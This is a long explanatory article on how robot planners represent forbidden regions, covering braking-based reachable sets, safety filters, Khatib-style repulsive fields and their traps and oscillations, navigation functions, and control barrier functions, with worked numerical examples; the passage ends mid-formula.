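# How Learned Planners Represent Forbidden Regions and Where That Representation Fails

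## Forbidden regions and what a safety constraint must do

A planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions or positions to reach a goal. A warehouse robot uses one to cross a floor, and a software agent uses one to decide which commands to run. Most planners must also avoid certain outcomes, such as colliding with something, entering a closed aisle or deleting a protected folder. Older robots did this with a repulsive field, a steering method in which the robot computes a push away from known obstacles and a pull toward the goal. Many newer planners are learned, meaning that training rather than hand-written rules determines their choices. They learn what to avoid from penalties, labelled examples, demonstrations or written instructions. How far anyone can rely on this learned avoidance depends on exactly what it is required to do, and control engineering has fairly precise terms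 for such requirements.

### States, regions and distances

The state of a system is the list of numbers needed to work out what it can do next. For a car, position, heading and speed are usually enough. Where the car can go from a given state depends on its dynamics, which are the rules by which the state changes, and its actuation limits, such as how hard it can brake. Most of the definitions below follow the standard ones set out in Derajić's (2026) dissertation, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*.

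The forbidden region, which many papers call the failure set, is the set of states the system must never enter. A state can include more than position. For example, a speed limit outside a school forbids some speeds in a place where the car is otherwise allowed.

For collisions, engineers usually describe the forbidden region by signed distance, which is the distance to the nearest obstacle surface, positive outside the obstacle and negative inside it. A point 3 m in front of a wall has a signed distance of +3 m, and a point half a metre inside the wall has −0.5 m. Designers often subtract a margin so that the value reaches zero before contact. For a whole robot, the signed distance is the smallest value over all points on its body, and it is normally approximated. *CrossSafe* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, encloses the robot in spheres and the obstacle in a box, so the computed distance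 can be negative when nothing is touching.

Some forbidden regions have no convenient formula. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid any terrain that would flip it over. This constraint is hard to write as a function of position and speed, and cases like it are a large part of why people want to learn the region instead.

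### When it is already too late

A car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall, on a road too narrow to steer around it. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. A car with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which here is 100/10 = 10 m. If the wall is 8 m away, the car can no longer avoid crashing, even though its signed distance of +8 m looks safe. With the brakes fully on, it still reaches the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

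A list of collisions is not enough because it omits states like this one. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which the system can no longer avoid entering the forbidden region, including the region itself. The remaining states form the safe set, from which the system can still stay out forever. Roboticists have an older term, "inevitable collision state", for a state in the tube but outside the forbidden region. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines it as a state from which every path the vehicle can fly eventually passes through a forbidden state.

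For the car, the boundary is easy to compute because the safety margin is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance. At 10 m/s, the margin is −2 m when the car is 8 m from the wall, which puts it in the tube, and +2 m at 12 m, where it is safe. Derajić shows that for much more complicated robots, the true safety margin likewise equals the signed distance minus a correction for the dynamics. The correction is never negative, so signed distance can overstate the margin but never understate it. The correction is generally hard to compute. Standard solvers divide the state space into a grid and work backwards from the forbidden region, which takes seconds to minutes and becomes impractical beyond roughly five or six state variables. Researchers are therefore interested in training a network to approximate the correction.

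The tube depends on the vehicle as well as the obstacle. The car needs 40 m to stop if its speed doubles, or 20 m if it keeps its original speed but has half the braking power. Qadri and colleagues computed tubes around the same circular obstacle for two simulated vehicles. The less agile vehicle, whose range of speed and turning commands was less than half the other's, had the larger tube. A boundary that is correct for one robot can therefore be wrong for its replacement. Disturbances such as wind also enlarge the tube, because a state counts as safe only if the system can stay out of the forbidden region under the worst disturbance the designers allow for.

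A repulsive field that depends only on distance accounts for none of this. Derajić notes that, in such methods, a direction computed from distance does not indicate whether the robot can still brake or turn in time. However strong the repulsion is near the wall, the brakes still provide only 5 m/s² of deceleration.

The idea also applies beyond vehicles. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the basic problem as present actions that break no constraint but lead to states where failure is unavoidable, and applies this to conversation. In its example, an assistant should specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user acts on its advice.

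### Starting safe and staying safe

Engineers want a safe set to be forward invariant, meaning that every trajectory that starts inside the set stays inside it. For a system with controls, each state in the set must have some permitted action that keeps the system in the set. The set of all states in which the car is not touching the wall fails this requirement, as the example of the car at 8 m shows. The set of states in which the car is stationary and not touching the wall meets it, but a car restricted to those states could not drive. The maximal safe set, which is the largest set that meets the requirement, lies between these two and is the complement of the tube.

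Invariance matters because it reduces a question about all future time to a question about the next step. If every action taken inside the set keeps the system in the set, the system never leaves. A single bad step breaks this guarantee, so choosing the right action on average is not enough.

### Penalties, constraints and filters

A planner can treat a forbidden region as a soft penalty or a hard constraint. A soft penalty makes plans that enter the region score worse but still allows them. Suppose a delivery robot minimizes travel time in seconds plus a penalty of 20 for crossing a closed area. If the detour adds 10 seconds, the robot takes it. If the detour adds 30, the robot crosses the closed area, which is the correct plan under its objective. With a penalty of 40, it would still cross whenever the detour added more than 40 seconds. A hard constraint excludes every plan that enters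 the region, however good the plan is otherwise.

Sometimes no plan satisfies a hard constraint. A network's estimate may be slightly off, or a new obstacle may appear, and the optimiser then returns no plan. Engineers therefore often add slack, which lets the program violate the constraint by some amount for a large penalty, so many constraints described as hard are soft in the code. Derajić's own filters use slack. The dissertation states that a finite penalty generally leaves a small violation when the constraint is active, and that the guarantee applies only while the slack is zero.

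Hard constraints are often placed in a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it only if it would break the constraint. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) describes three parts: a monitor that scores the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a rule for intervening. In the braking example, the fallback is full braking, and the monitor computes how much room would remain if braking began after the proposed action. Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and every tenth of a second the planner proposes to keep rolling. The first proposal takes the car to 11 m, which leaves 1 m to spare, so the filter allows it. The second takes it to 10 m, with nothing to spare. The third would take it to 9 m, too close to stop in time, so the filter brakes instead. The car stops right at the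 wall, which is why designers add a margin to the braking distance.

All this assumes that the filter has an accurate estimate of the car's position. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs besides correct optimisation: fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. At 10 m/s, a position estimate that is 0.2 seconds old is off by 2 m.

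### Three tests for a safety constraint

A planner's avoidance of a region must meet three requirements to work as a constraint. Avoiding the region most of the time is not enough, and a method may meet one requirement and fail another.

1. It must hold whatever goal the planner pursues.
2. It must hold in states that training did not cover.
3. It must hold when the planner's own optimisation pushes against it.

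The main strength of filters is that their safety guarantee does not depend on the goal. Borquez and Fisac restate the central theorem that, provided its assumptions hold, the filter keeps the system safe for every task policy from any starting point the monitor certifies. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves a similar result for richer requirements, such as rules about the order of events. A planner that has only learned good routes offers no comparable guarantee. Its avoidance may be a by-product of the goals it trained on, and placing a goal behind the obstacle would test this. Avoidance with repulsive fields also depends on the goal, because the robot follows the sum of the obstacle's push and the goal's pull, and moving the goal changes that sum.

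A safety filter can protect a policy in unfamiliar states, but its guarantee holds only under the dynamics it assumes. Borquez and Fisac trained a simulated racing car on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then ran it on three tracks with sharp corners, including right turns. Without a filter, it crashed in 45 of 60 laps. With a filter built on the simulator's true dynamics, it never crashed. They then lowered the tyre friction from 1.05 to 0.6 without updating the filter. A permissive version, which let the car give up as much as 55% of its remaining clearance in one step, crashed in 10 of 60 laps. A cautious version with a limit of 8% completed all 60 because it kept enough spare margin, but its safety was no longer guaranteed.

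If the filter's monitor is also a trained network, the same problem recurs and is worse. Derajić points out that a small error near the boundary can flip the sign of the monitor's output and label an unsafe state safe, and that low error on sampled states does not guarantee low error on the states between them.

The least familiar requirement is that a safety constraint must withstand the planner's own search. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies planners that search against a world model, a learned network that predicts what follows from an action. The search draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new ones around those, and repeats. On a task of steering through a door between two rooms, the plan's success rate fell from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling.

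This happens because the planner selects for high scores. A sequence can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and a longer search finds more of the second kind. Scores computed from the model's own predictions were little better than chance at separating failing plans from working ones. The effect varied across the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved in some earlier round, and the other six lost at most 8%.

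Tian and colleagues measured missed goals rather than entries into a forbidden region, but the mechanism isn't specific to goals. If a learned boundary marks a few dangerous states as safe, and a shortcut runs through one of them, a planner that searches hard enough will tend to find it. Random testing could easily miss that state because it doesn't search for shortcuts. An exactly correct boundary would have no mislabeled states, which is why the theorem about "every task policy" can include policies that search for weaknesses. With a learned boundary, we have to ask how many mislabeled states there are and how easily the planner reaches them.

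### Safety and progress

Safety here means never entering the forbidden region, and progress means still reaching the goal. They need to be measured separately because either is trivial to achieve alone. For example, a car that stays parked outside the forbidden region is safe but makes no progress.

Both families of methods can make this exchange without anyone intending it. In a repulsive field, the push from obstacles and the pull toward the goal can cancel, trapping the robot so that it stops or circles somewhere other than the goal, even though it has hit nothing. Planners that guard against the worst each pedestrian might do can find no permitted way through a dense crowd, which is commonly called the freezing robot problem (Derajić). Stopping is also not safe for every machine, since a fixed-wing aircraft cannot halt in the air.

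In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) quantified the trade-off for learned filters. A planner steered a ball through a U-shaped maze in which a block appeared at a random position. They kept the planner fixed and changed only the filter. Three of the filters used a latent state, which is a network's compressed representation of what the camera sees. A reference filter read the block's true position from the simulator.

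| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True state (reference) | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| World model's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent state trained jointly on safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate network trained on safety labels | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The first two columns count the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal, and the last two count all 150. The jointly trained filter had the fewest collisions of the three learned filters, but it also stopped the ball short of the goal about two times in three. Collisions and goals reached have to be considered together, because goals alone would give no reason to use a filter.

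The separate network did well on both counts, so the trade-off is not inevitable. It had better information about where the block was. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and harmless in the other. The filter on the world model's latent state distinguished none of the pairs, while the filter on the separate network distinguished 86%. A filter that cannot detect where the block is must reject many harmless pushes to catch the dangerous ones. The evidence comes from only one maze and 150 episodes, but it is enough to support the modest practical lesson that a low collision count means little unless one also knows how often the robot reached its goal. Some researchers already report these measures separately. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*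 (2026), for instance, gives task success, hazard rate and the share of steps on which the filter rejected the planned action.

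## How repulsive fields steer a robot, and why it gets stuck or oscillates

The standard repulsive field comes from *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (Khatib, 1986). At the time, a planning program usually handled collision avoidance by computing a complete safe path and sending it to the motors. These programs typically ran orders of magnitude slower than the robot could respond, so the robot reacted late when an obstacle moved. Khatib put avoidance into the motor control. The pull from the goal and the pushes from nearby obstacles depend only on the robot's current position, so their sum takes little computation. On a PUMA 560 industrial arm, the control loop ran 225 times a second.

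### Building the field

The field is easiest to picture as a landscape. Every position x has a height, which engineers call the potential, and the force points straight downhill with a strength equal to the slope. The goal sits at the bottom of a bowl:

U_att = ½ K_att ‖x − x_goal‖²

The slope of this bowl is K_att times the distance to the goal. With K_att = 1, the pull on a robot 5 m from the goal is 5, and it falls to zero as the robot arrives.

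Each obstacle is a hill. Let ρ be the distance from the robot to the obstacle's surface, and let ρ₀ be the radius of influence, beyond which the obstacle has no effect. Then:

U_rep = ½ K_rep (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² when ρ ≤ ρ₀, and 0 otherwise

The hill has height zero at ρ₀ and rises without limit at the surface. Its slope with respect to ρ is K_rep (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) × (−1/ρ²). The minus sign means that height falls as the robot moves away, so the downhill force points away from the obstacle:

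F_rep = K_rep (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) (1/ρ²) n

Here n is the unit vector pointing from the obstacle toward the robot. For a round obstacle, it is (x − x_obs)/‖x − x_obs‖. With K_rep = 1 and ρ₀ = 1 m, the push is 0.14 at a distance of 0.9 m, 4 at 0.5 m and 100 at 0.2 m. With several obstacles, the robot adds their pushes together.

Khatib writes that the choice of ρ₀ depends on the robot's speed and on how well it can slow down. This only partly solves the braking problem. The car in the earlier example needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s with its brakes fully on. If ρ₀ is 10 m, the push starts from zero at that distance, so the car brakes too gently at first and then needs more than full braking later. In theory, nothing can cross the hill because it is infinitely high. Koditschek (1989), in *Autonomous Mobile Robots Controlled by Navigation Functions*, lists the infinite height among the method's basic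 problems, because no motor can supply an infinite force and nobody had clear guarantees about when the available force would be enough.

### Two obstacles and four radii

*Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields* (Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2020) includes a small simulation in which the robot's behaviour depends heavily on ρ₀. The robot is a point that starts at (0, 0) and heads for (3, 5), with distances in metres. It must stay at least 0.5 m from each of two obstacles, at (1, 2) and (2.5, 3), so ρ is the distance to the obstacle minus 0.5. Both gains are 1, and the robot's velocity equals the total force. The robot reaches the goal with ρ₀ = 1, gets stuck with 0.5, reaches the goal again with 0.25, and starts to oscillate with 0.1.

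The middle value of ρ₀ can be worse than both its neighbours because the fields can close the gap between the obstacles without pushing the robot far enough to go round. The two obstacles are 1.80 m apart, so the gap between their clearance circles is 0.80 m. With ρ₀ = 0.25, the fields leave a strip 0.3 m wide with no repulsion, and the robot passes through it. With ρ₀ = 1, the fields close the gap, but the first obstacle pushes the robot so far to the right that it goes round the outside of the second.

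The force derived above gives such a trap at ρ₀ = 0.7, near the point (2.14, 2.10). The three forces there are:

| Source | Sideways (x) | Upward (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.86 | 2.90 |
| First obstacle | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Second obstacle | −1.19 | −2.94 |

The forces at this point cancel to within rounding. The second obstacle is between the robot and its goal. Without the first obstacle, the robot would pass the second on the left, but the first pushes it slightly to the right and prevents this. The point is a local minimum of the potential, so a robot that comes close enough settles there.

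This force, however, produces no trap at ρ₀ = 0.5. The difference probably comes from the gradient printed in the paper by Singletary and colleagues, which uses the goal's position where it should use the obstacle's and divides by ρ instead of the distance to the obstacle's centre. Dividing by ρ makes the push stronger and creates a trap at the mouth of the gap when ρ₀ = 0.5. With either version, a modest change in one setting determines whether the robot arrives, and the designer can't tell from the formula which values are bad for a particular layout.

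A single round obstacle can't trap the robot in this field. Push and pull also cancel directly behind it, as seen from the goal, but a step to either side lets the robot slide around the curve and get closer to the goal. A long flat wall can trap the robot, because moving sideways from the point directly behind it takes the robot further from the goal. A U-shaped obstacle is even worse. Khatib acknowledged in the original paper that the robot can come to rest before reaching its goal in a cluttered environment, because the method uses only local information about its surroundings.

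The oscillation at ρ₀ = 0.1 has another cause, which is that the computer moves the point in steps. A point moving continuously downhill couldn't swing back and forth, because its height would only ever fall. The push also rises more steeply in a narrower field. Just inside the edge, it grows by 1/ρ₀⁴ per metre, which is 1 for ρ₀ = 1 but 10,000 for ρ₀ = 0.1. Suppose each step lasts a millisecond and the robot approaches the first obstacle at 4 m/s. One step from the edge of the field takes it 4 mm in, where the push is about 45 m/s. The next step pushes it about 4 cm back out, and it takes about ten steps to return before the cycle repeats.

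Real robots also have mass. Singletary and colleagues repeated the test with a point robot that must accelerate to reach the velocity the field specifies. With ρ₀ at 1 or 2, the robot stayed at least the required 0.5 m from obstacles but oscillated heavily on the way to the first one. With ρ₀ at 0.5, the oscillations went away, but the robot came within 0.5 m of an obstacle.

They then flew a quadrotor with a gentler repulsive force that stays finite, tuned in simulation until the oscillations vanished in practical cases. The simulated quadrotor still oscillated in front of a wall and at a doorway 0.7 m wide, and could not get past either. With the same tuning, the real aircraft, which detected obstacles with a laser scanner, oscillated considerably more and also failed to pass the narrow doorway. The paper mainly compares repulsive fields with barrier functions, and it proves that any such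 field yields a barrier function.

### The experiments on CARMEL

*Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Koren and Borenstein, 1991) gives the most thorough account of these faults on a moving machine, and predates the quadrotor tests by nearly thirty years. Koren and Borenstein had built a field method for CARMEL, a 125 kg wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. The method kept a grid of 10 cm cells, each storing a confidence value for the presence of an obstacle. Every occupied cell within a 3.3 m square around the robot pushed it away with a force proportional to that confidence and inversely proportional to the squared distance. The target pulled it with a constant force. The robot turned toward the direction of the total force at a rate proportional to its heading error.

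CARMEL had a ring of 24 ultrasonic sensors, but for these experiments Koren and Borenstein switched them off and entered the obstacles into the grid by hand. This made the runs repeatable and ruled out noisy readings as an explanation. The motors, mass and computing delay were still real. To set the balance between push and pull, they drove the robot at full speed straight toward an obstacle about 40 cm across and chose the ratio at which it barely missed. This ratio, f, averaged 0.8, and they used that value for all the other runs.

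They describe four faults, which they consider inherent in the method:

- The robot gets trapped, for instance in a dead end.
- It may refuse to pass between two close obstacles, such as the sides of a door frame, because their combined push points straight back from the opening.
- It can oscillate when it travels beside an obstacle.
- It oscillates more severely in narrow passages, where walls push from both sides.

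Traps were the best known of the four problems, but Koren and Borenstein thought them manageable because the robot can detect that it is stuck and call a planner that uses the whole map. They were more worried about oscillation, which appears only when a real robot moves fast. Most researchers were working in simulation, and those with real robots drove them too slowly to see it.

The oscillation comes from acting on old information. Suppose the robot drifts toward a wall. The field asks for a turn away, but the computer takes a time T to sample the situation, and the steering motor takes a further time τ to respond. At speed V, the robot travels about V(T + τ) before the turn takes effect. By then it needs a different correction, and if the field reacts sharply to small changes in distance, the late correction overshoots. Let N be the change in the commanded heading, in radians, for each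 metre the robot moves sideways. Koren and Borenstein's analysis gives the condition for stable motion as:

N V (T + τ) < 1

The steering gain, which sets how quickly the robot turns toward the commanded heading, cancels out of this condition. Under the analysis's assumptions of small angles and a short sampling time, adjusting that gain therefore won't stabilize the robot, but slowing it down, shortening the delay or weakening the field will.

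In a corridor, N is simple to work out. Let both walls be a distance L from the centre line, and let the robot, of width W, drift a small distance y to one side. Each wall pushes in proportion to Wⁿ divided by the nth power of its distance. When the robot is on the centre line the two pushes cancel, and when it drifts they leave a net push back proportional to 2nWⁿy/Lⁿ⁺¹. Dividing by the forward pull gives N = 2nWⁿf/Lⁿ⁺¹, and the stability condition becomes the one Koren and Borenstein print:

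Lⁿ⁺¹ > 2nWⁿV(T + τ)f

This derivation shows that L, which they call only "the environment parameter", must be the distance from the robot's centre to each wall, or half the corridor's width. Their values are n = 2, V = 0.8 m/s, T = 0.065 s, τ = 0.3 s and f = 0.8. They don't give the robot's width, but the sensor ring is 0.8 m across, so W = 0.8 m is reasonable. With these values, the robot travels 0.29 m before a correction takes effect, and L³ must exceed 0.60, so L must exceed 0.84 m. The corridor must therefore be wider than about 1.7 m, which is more than twice the robot's width.

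CARMEL behaved as the condition predicts. Koren and Borenstein ran it along a wide corridor and a narrow one, each with a left wall that jutted inward after 4 m. In the wide corridor, the robot adjusted its path smoothly. In the narrow one, it began to swing from side to side and eventually collided. The collision matters for judging the field as a safety device because the avoidance was working as designed and had the exact positions of the walls.

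The formula also shows that strengthening the repulsion makes this failure more likely. If f doubles, the narrowest stable corridor grows from 1.7 m to 2.1 m. Halving the speed instead reduces it to 1.3 m. An engineer who strengthens the repulsion after a near miss may therefore make a collision more likely. But anyone with five measured numbers can use the formula to predict this failure before the robot moves.

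### A landscape with only one hollow

If adding hills together creates unwanted hollows, one remedy is to combine them differently. Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, introduced the navigation function, a smooth landscape whose only hollow is at the goal and whose height is the same, and greatest, along every obstacle's edge. They gave an explicit formula for a round room containing separate round obstacles:

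φ = γ / (γᵏ + β)^(1/k)

Here γ is the squared distance to the goal, and β is a product with one factor for each obstacle and one for the outer wall. Each factor shrinks to zero at the edge of its obstacle or wall. φ is 0 at the goal, where γ = 0, and 1 at any edge, where β = 0 and so φ = γ/γ. Everywhere else φ lies between 0 and 1.

Increasing k, a whole-number tuning parameter, removes the traps. The landscape is level only where the slopes of γ and β balance, which requires kβ∇γ = γ∇β. As k grows, this balance becomes possible only where β is tiny, close to an edge. Near a round obstacle, a level spot always has a downhill direction sideways along the curve, so it is not a hollow. Near the outer wall, a large enough k leaves no level spots that could trap the robot. Rimon and Koditschek proved that for every valid layout there is some value of k beyond which the goal is the only hollow.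 *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions* (Lang and Rimon, 2026) calculates how large k must be to clear level spots from the space away from the obstacles, and extends the approach to three-dimensional spheres and cylinders, such as the columns of a parking garage.

Keeping the height finite also deals with momentum, as Koditschek's tutorial shows. Suppose a robot slides along a short track while a spring pulls it toward a goal near one end. If released from the far end, the robot may overshoot the goal and run off the near end. This can't happen if the spring is replaced with a landscape of height 1 at both ends. The robot's total energy is its height plus its energy of motion, and friction can only reduce it. A robot that starts at rest anywhere inside has a total below 1, so it never has enough energy to reach an end. The same is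 true of a robot that starts out moving, as long as its initial total energy is below 1. The motors don't need to supply infinite force, but they must still supply the force set by the slope.

### Why every obstacle leaves a saddle

Even a navigation function doesn't bring the robot to the goal from every starting point. Depending on where it starts, the robot passes an obstacle on the left or on the right. If it starts exactly on the line between these two sets of starting points, it follows the line to a saddle point, where the function is level but rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) computes an example with the goal at (0, 0) and an obstacle of radius 1 centred at (4, 0). The saddle lies at about (5.69, 0), directly behind the obstacle as seen from the goal.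 A robot that starts behind the obstacle stops at the saddle if it starts exactly on the horizontal axis, but eventually reaches the goal if it starts slightly above or below it.

No cleverer formula can remove these points. Koditschek had argued as much in a 1987 paper, and for a flat room a simple count shows why. Take any navigation function in a room with M separate obstacles. The numbers of level points of each kind must satisfy:

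hollows − saddles + peaks = 1 − M

If the potential has exactly one minimum, the number of saddle points equals the number of obstacles plus the number of maxima, so a room with ten obstacles has at least ten saddle points. This relation follows from the shape of the room and holds however the potential varies inside it.

In practice, saddles are much less of a problem than traps. The starting points that lead to a saddle form lines with no area, so a robot placed at random has zero probability of starting on one, and the slightest disturbance pushes a robot off the line. But the slope near a saddle is small, so a robot that passes close by can slow down there. Two robots that start a millimetre apart on either side of such a line will also go opposite ways around the obstacle.

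The limit extends beyond potentials. Rimon and Koditschek point out that no smooth rule assigning a direction of motion to each position can bring a robot to the goal from every starting point, because the space has holes. This also applies to a trained network if its output varies smoothly with position and it has no memory. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems* avoids the limit by giving up smoothness and letting the controller switch between settings.

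### What the remedies cost

To build a navigation function, the designer must know every obstacle's position and shape in advance, and the robot can't simply add a new push when its sensors find something. Rimon and Koditschek (1990), in *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, call the assumption of perfect prior information "obviously unrealistic" and leave its removal to later work. They handle more complicated obstacles by mathematically deforming the room into one with round obstacles, using the known formula there, and mapping the result back to the original room. The amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of independent ways the robot can move. Lang and Rimon say that such deformations also depend heavily on the particular environment and are hard to extend to three dimensions.

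Without the deformation, the guarantee depends on the obstacles' shapes. For round obstacles and an ordinary squared distance to the goal, *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles* (2016) shows that a large enough k always works. For elongated obstacles, *Navigation of a Quadratic Potential with Ellipsoidal Obstacles* (2019) gives a condition on the shape. If an obstacle doesn't meet that condition, a trap may remain on the side facing away from the goal, as in the flat-wall problem, and increasing k doesn't necessarily remove it.

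Harmonic potentials remove traps in another way. They solve Laplace's equation, which makes the height at each point equal the average height around it. A hollow would have to be lower than everything around it, so none can form inside the free space. However, the computer must solve the equation for the whole space at once. *Smooth Feedback Motion Planning with Reduced Curvature* (2026) says this computation restricts the method in real-time use and for robots with many joints. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points for a robot on a floor and a trillion for an arm with six joints.

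The wavefront planner described in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also works on a grid. It spreads outward from the goal, numbering each free cell by its distance from the goal along open paths, so that every reachable cell has a neighbour with a lower number. This removes the traps, but it requires a search of the entire map and so loses the quick local calculation that made Khatib's field attractive.

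Simpler repairs keep the field and deal with its traps. The same textbook mentions adding a small random movement to knock the robot out of a hollow, which may help in a shallow one but isn't guaranteed to work in a deep dead end. *The Bulldozer Technique* (2025) divides the field into blocks, compares each block's height with its neighbours', and marks the places where the robot would get stuck so that the program can remove them beforehand. Because this method works on the whole field, the program needs the relevant part of the map before the robot sets off.

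Koren and Borenstein gave up potential fields. Their replacement, the vector field histogram, keeps CARMEL's grid but doesn't add forces, so two door posts no longer combine to push the robot away from the door. It measures how densely obstacles fill each direction around the robot, then steers into a sufficiently clear sector near the direction of the target. They report smooth motion without oscillation on the same hardware and with the same sampling time. The method still uses only data about the robot's immediate surroundings, so it can steer into an open sector that leads to a dead end. A version from 2000 added a search several moves ahead before accepting a direction.

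Khatib suggested from the start that a slower planner pick a series of intermediate goals and the field handle the detailed motion between them. This suits potential fields, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* still describes as a fast method for local planning and obstacle avoidance. But each intermediate goal moves the places where push and pull cancel, so a layout with no traps for one goal may have one for the next.

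## Barrier conditions, and the traps that remain

A repulsive field pushes a robot whenever it is near an obstacle, even if it is already driving away. Many safety filters use a different rule, which limits how fast the robot may approach and otherwise leaves it alone. The rule relies on a control barrier function, h, which is positive on safe states and negative on unsafe ones, so the safe set is every state x with h(x) ≥ 0. For a robot near a wall, h can simply be the distance to the wall. The filter then requires:

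dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 m from the wall may approach at up to 2 m/s, and a robot 0.5 m away at up to 0.5 m/s. At the wall, it may not move any closer. A robot that always approaches at the limit halves its distance about every 0.7 seconds but never reaches the wall. So h cannot become negative if it starts positive, which makes the safe set forward invariant. The racing-car filters described earlier apply the same rule in discrete time by letting the car lose at most a fixed share of its remaining clearance per step.

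### Changing the action as little as possible

Suppose the computer can set the robot's velocity v directly, and the planner proposes v_des. The rate of change of h is then ∇h·v, where the gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest. The filter looks for the permitted velocity closest to the proposed one:

minimise ‖v − v_des‖² subject to ∇h·v ≥ −αh

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it has a squared objective and linear constraints, and computers solve such problems quickly. With a single constraint, there is even a formula for the answer. Let Ψ = ∇h·v_des + αh, which is the margin by which the proposed velocity meets the condition. Then:

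v = v_des if Ψ ≥ 0

v = v_des − Ψ ∇h/‖∇h‖² if Ψ < 0

Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from a wall, with α = 1, and the planner proposes moving at 2 m/s toward the wall and 1 m/s along it. The limit on approach speed is 0.5 m/s, so Ψ = −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, and the filter adds 1.5 m/s away from the wall. The robot then approaches at 0.5 m/s and still moves along the wall at 1 m/s. If the planner had proposed approaching at 0.3 m/s, or driving away, the filter would have changed nothing. The repulsive force from the previous section, with gain and radius both set to 1, is 4 at this distance for all of these proposed velocities.

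Li and Sun (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields and Safety Filters*, derive a push-and-pull controller from a barrier filter, but they have to tighten the barrier condition to do it. Inside the obstacle's radius of influence, the tightened condition requires the robot to retreat instead of only limiting its approach. The repulsive potential must fall at a rate equal to the square of its slope.

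The safety margin from the earlier braking example, h = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the wall, is a valid barrier function for the car. Full braking reduces both terms at the same rate and keeps h constant, so every state with h ≥ 0 has a permitted action. Distance alone is not a valid barrier function because the car needs room to brake.

### Turning a repulsive potential into a barrier

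Singletary and colleagues prove that any repulsive potential U of the usual kind yields a barrier function:

h = 1/(1 + U) − δ

Here δ is a small positive constant. Far from the obstacle, U is 0 and h is 1 − δ. At the required clearance, U becomes infinite and h falls to −δ. So h reaches zero when U = 1/δ − 1, just before the robot gets that close. For Khatib's potential with a gain of 1, a radius of influence of 1 m and δ = 0.001, this happens about 2 cm outside the required clearance.

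The proof first shows that ∇h is never zero on the surface h = 0. The gradient is −∇U/(1 + U)², which can vanish only where U is flat, and if δ is small enough, the surface lies inside the radius of influence, where U always has a slope. A robot that can take any velocity can therefore always meet the barrier condition, and in the safe set it can do so by standing still. The general theorem on barrier functions then guarantees that it stays in the set. If it starts in the thin strip where h is negative, the condition forces h to rise, which moves the robot back toward the safe set.

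The attractive potential is used separately in this scheme. Its downhill direction becomes v_des, which the quadratic program changes only when necessary. The theorem assumes direct control of velocity, so it does not solve the braking problem. Singletary and colleagues extend it to other dynamics only when the potential meets an additional condition, and a potential that depends on distance alone fails that condition for a car driving fast at a wall.

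In simulations of the layout with two obstacles, the repulsive field reached the goal, got stuck or oscillated depending on its radius. The barrier filter reached the goal without oscillating for every α tested, and it made smaller detours. When the simulated robot was given mass that the filter didn't account for, it kept its clearance with α at 0.5 and 1 but not at 2, so the filter still needed tuning once its model was wrong.

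The quadrotor tests described earlier used an untuned barrier filter with α = 1. The aircraft had to reach a point 5 m ahead while staying at least 0.3 m from everything its laser scanner detected. In simulation, the filter never caused oscillation, and it let the aircraft pass closer to obstacles safely. The real flights gave similar results, including a successful pass through the 0.7 m doorway where the field had failed. When a pilot tried to fly the aircraft at obstacles, the filter prevented a crash. This is good evidence that the filter is smoother, though it comes from one aircraft and a handful of layouts. The formal guarantee did not cover these flights, because the filter treated the quadrotor as if it could change velocity instantly.

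In the last test, a large wall stood between the quadrotor and its goal. With the barrier filter, the quadrotor no longer oscillated in front of the wall, but stopped smoothly and stayed there.

### Where a filtered robot comes to rest

The quadrotor stopped because its desired velocity pointed straight at the wall. The filter removed the part of that velocity directed into the wall, and nothing was left. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that this is the only way such a filter can create a new resting point. For a robot with direct control of its velocity, a point x* other than the goal is a resting point exactly when:

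h(x*) = 0 and v_des(x*) = −c ∇h(x*) for some c > 0

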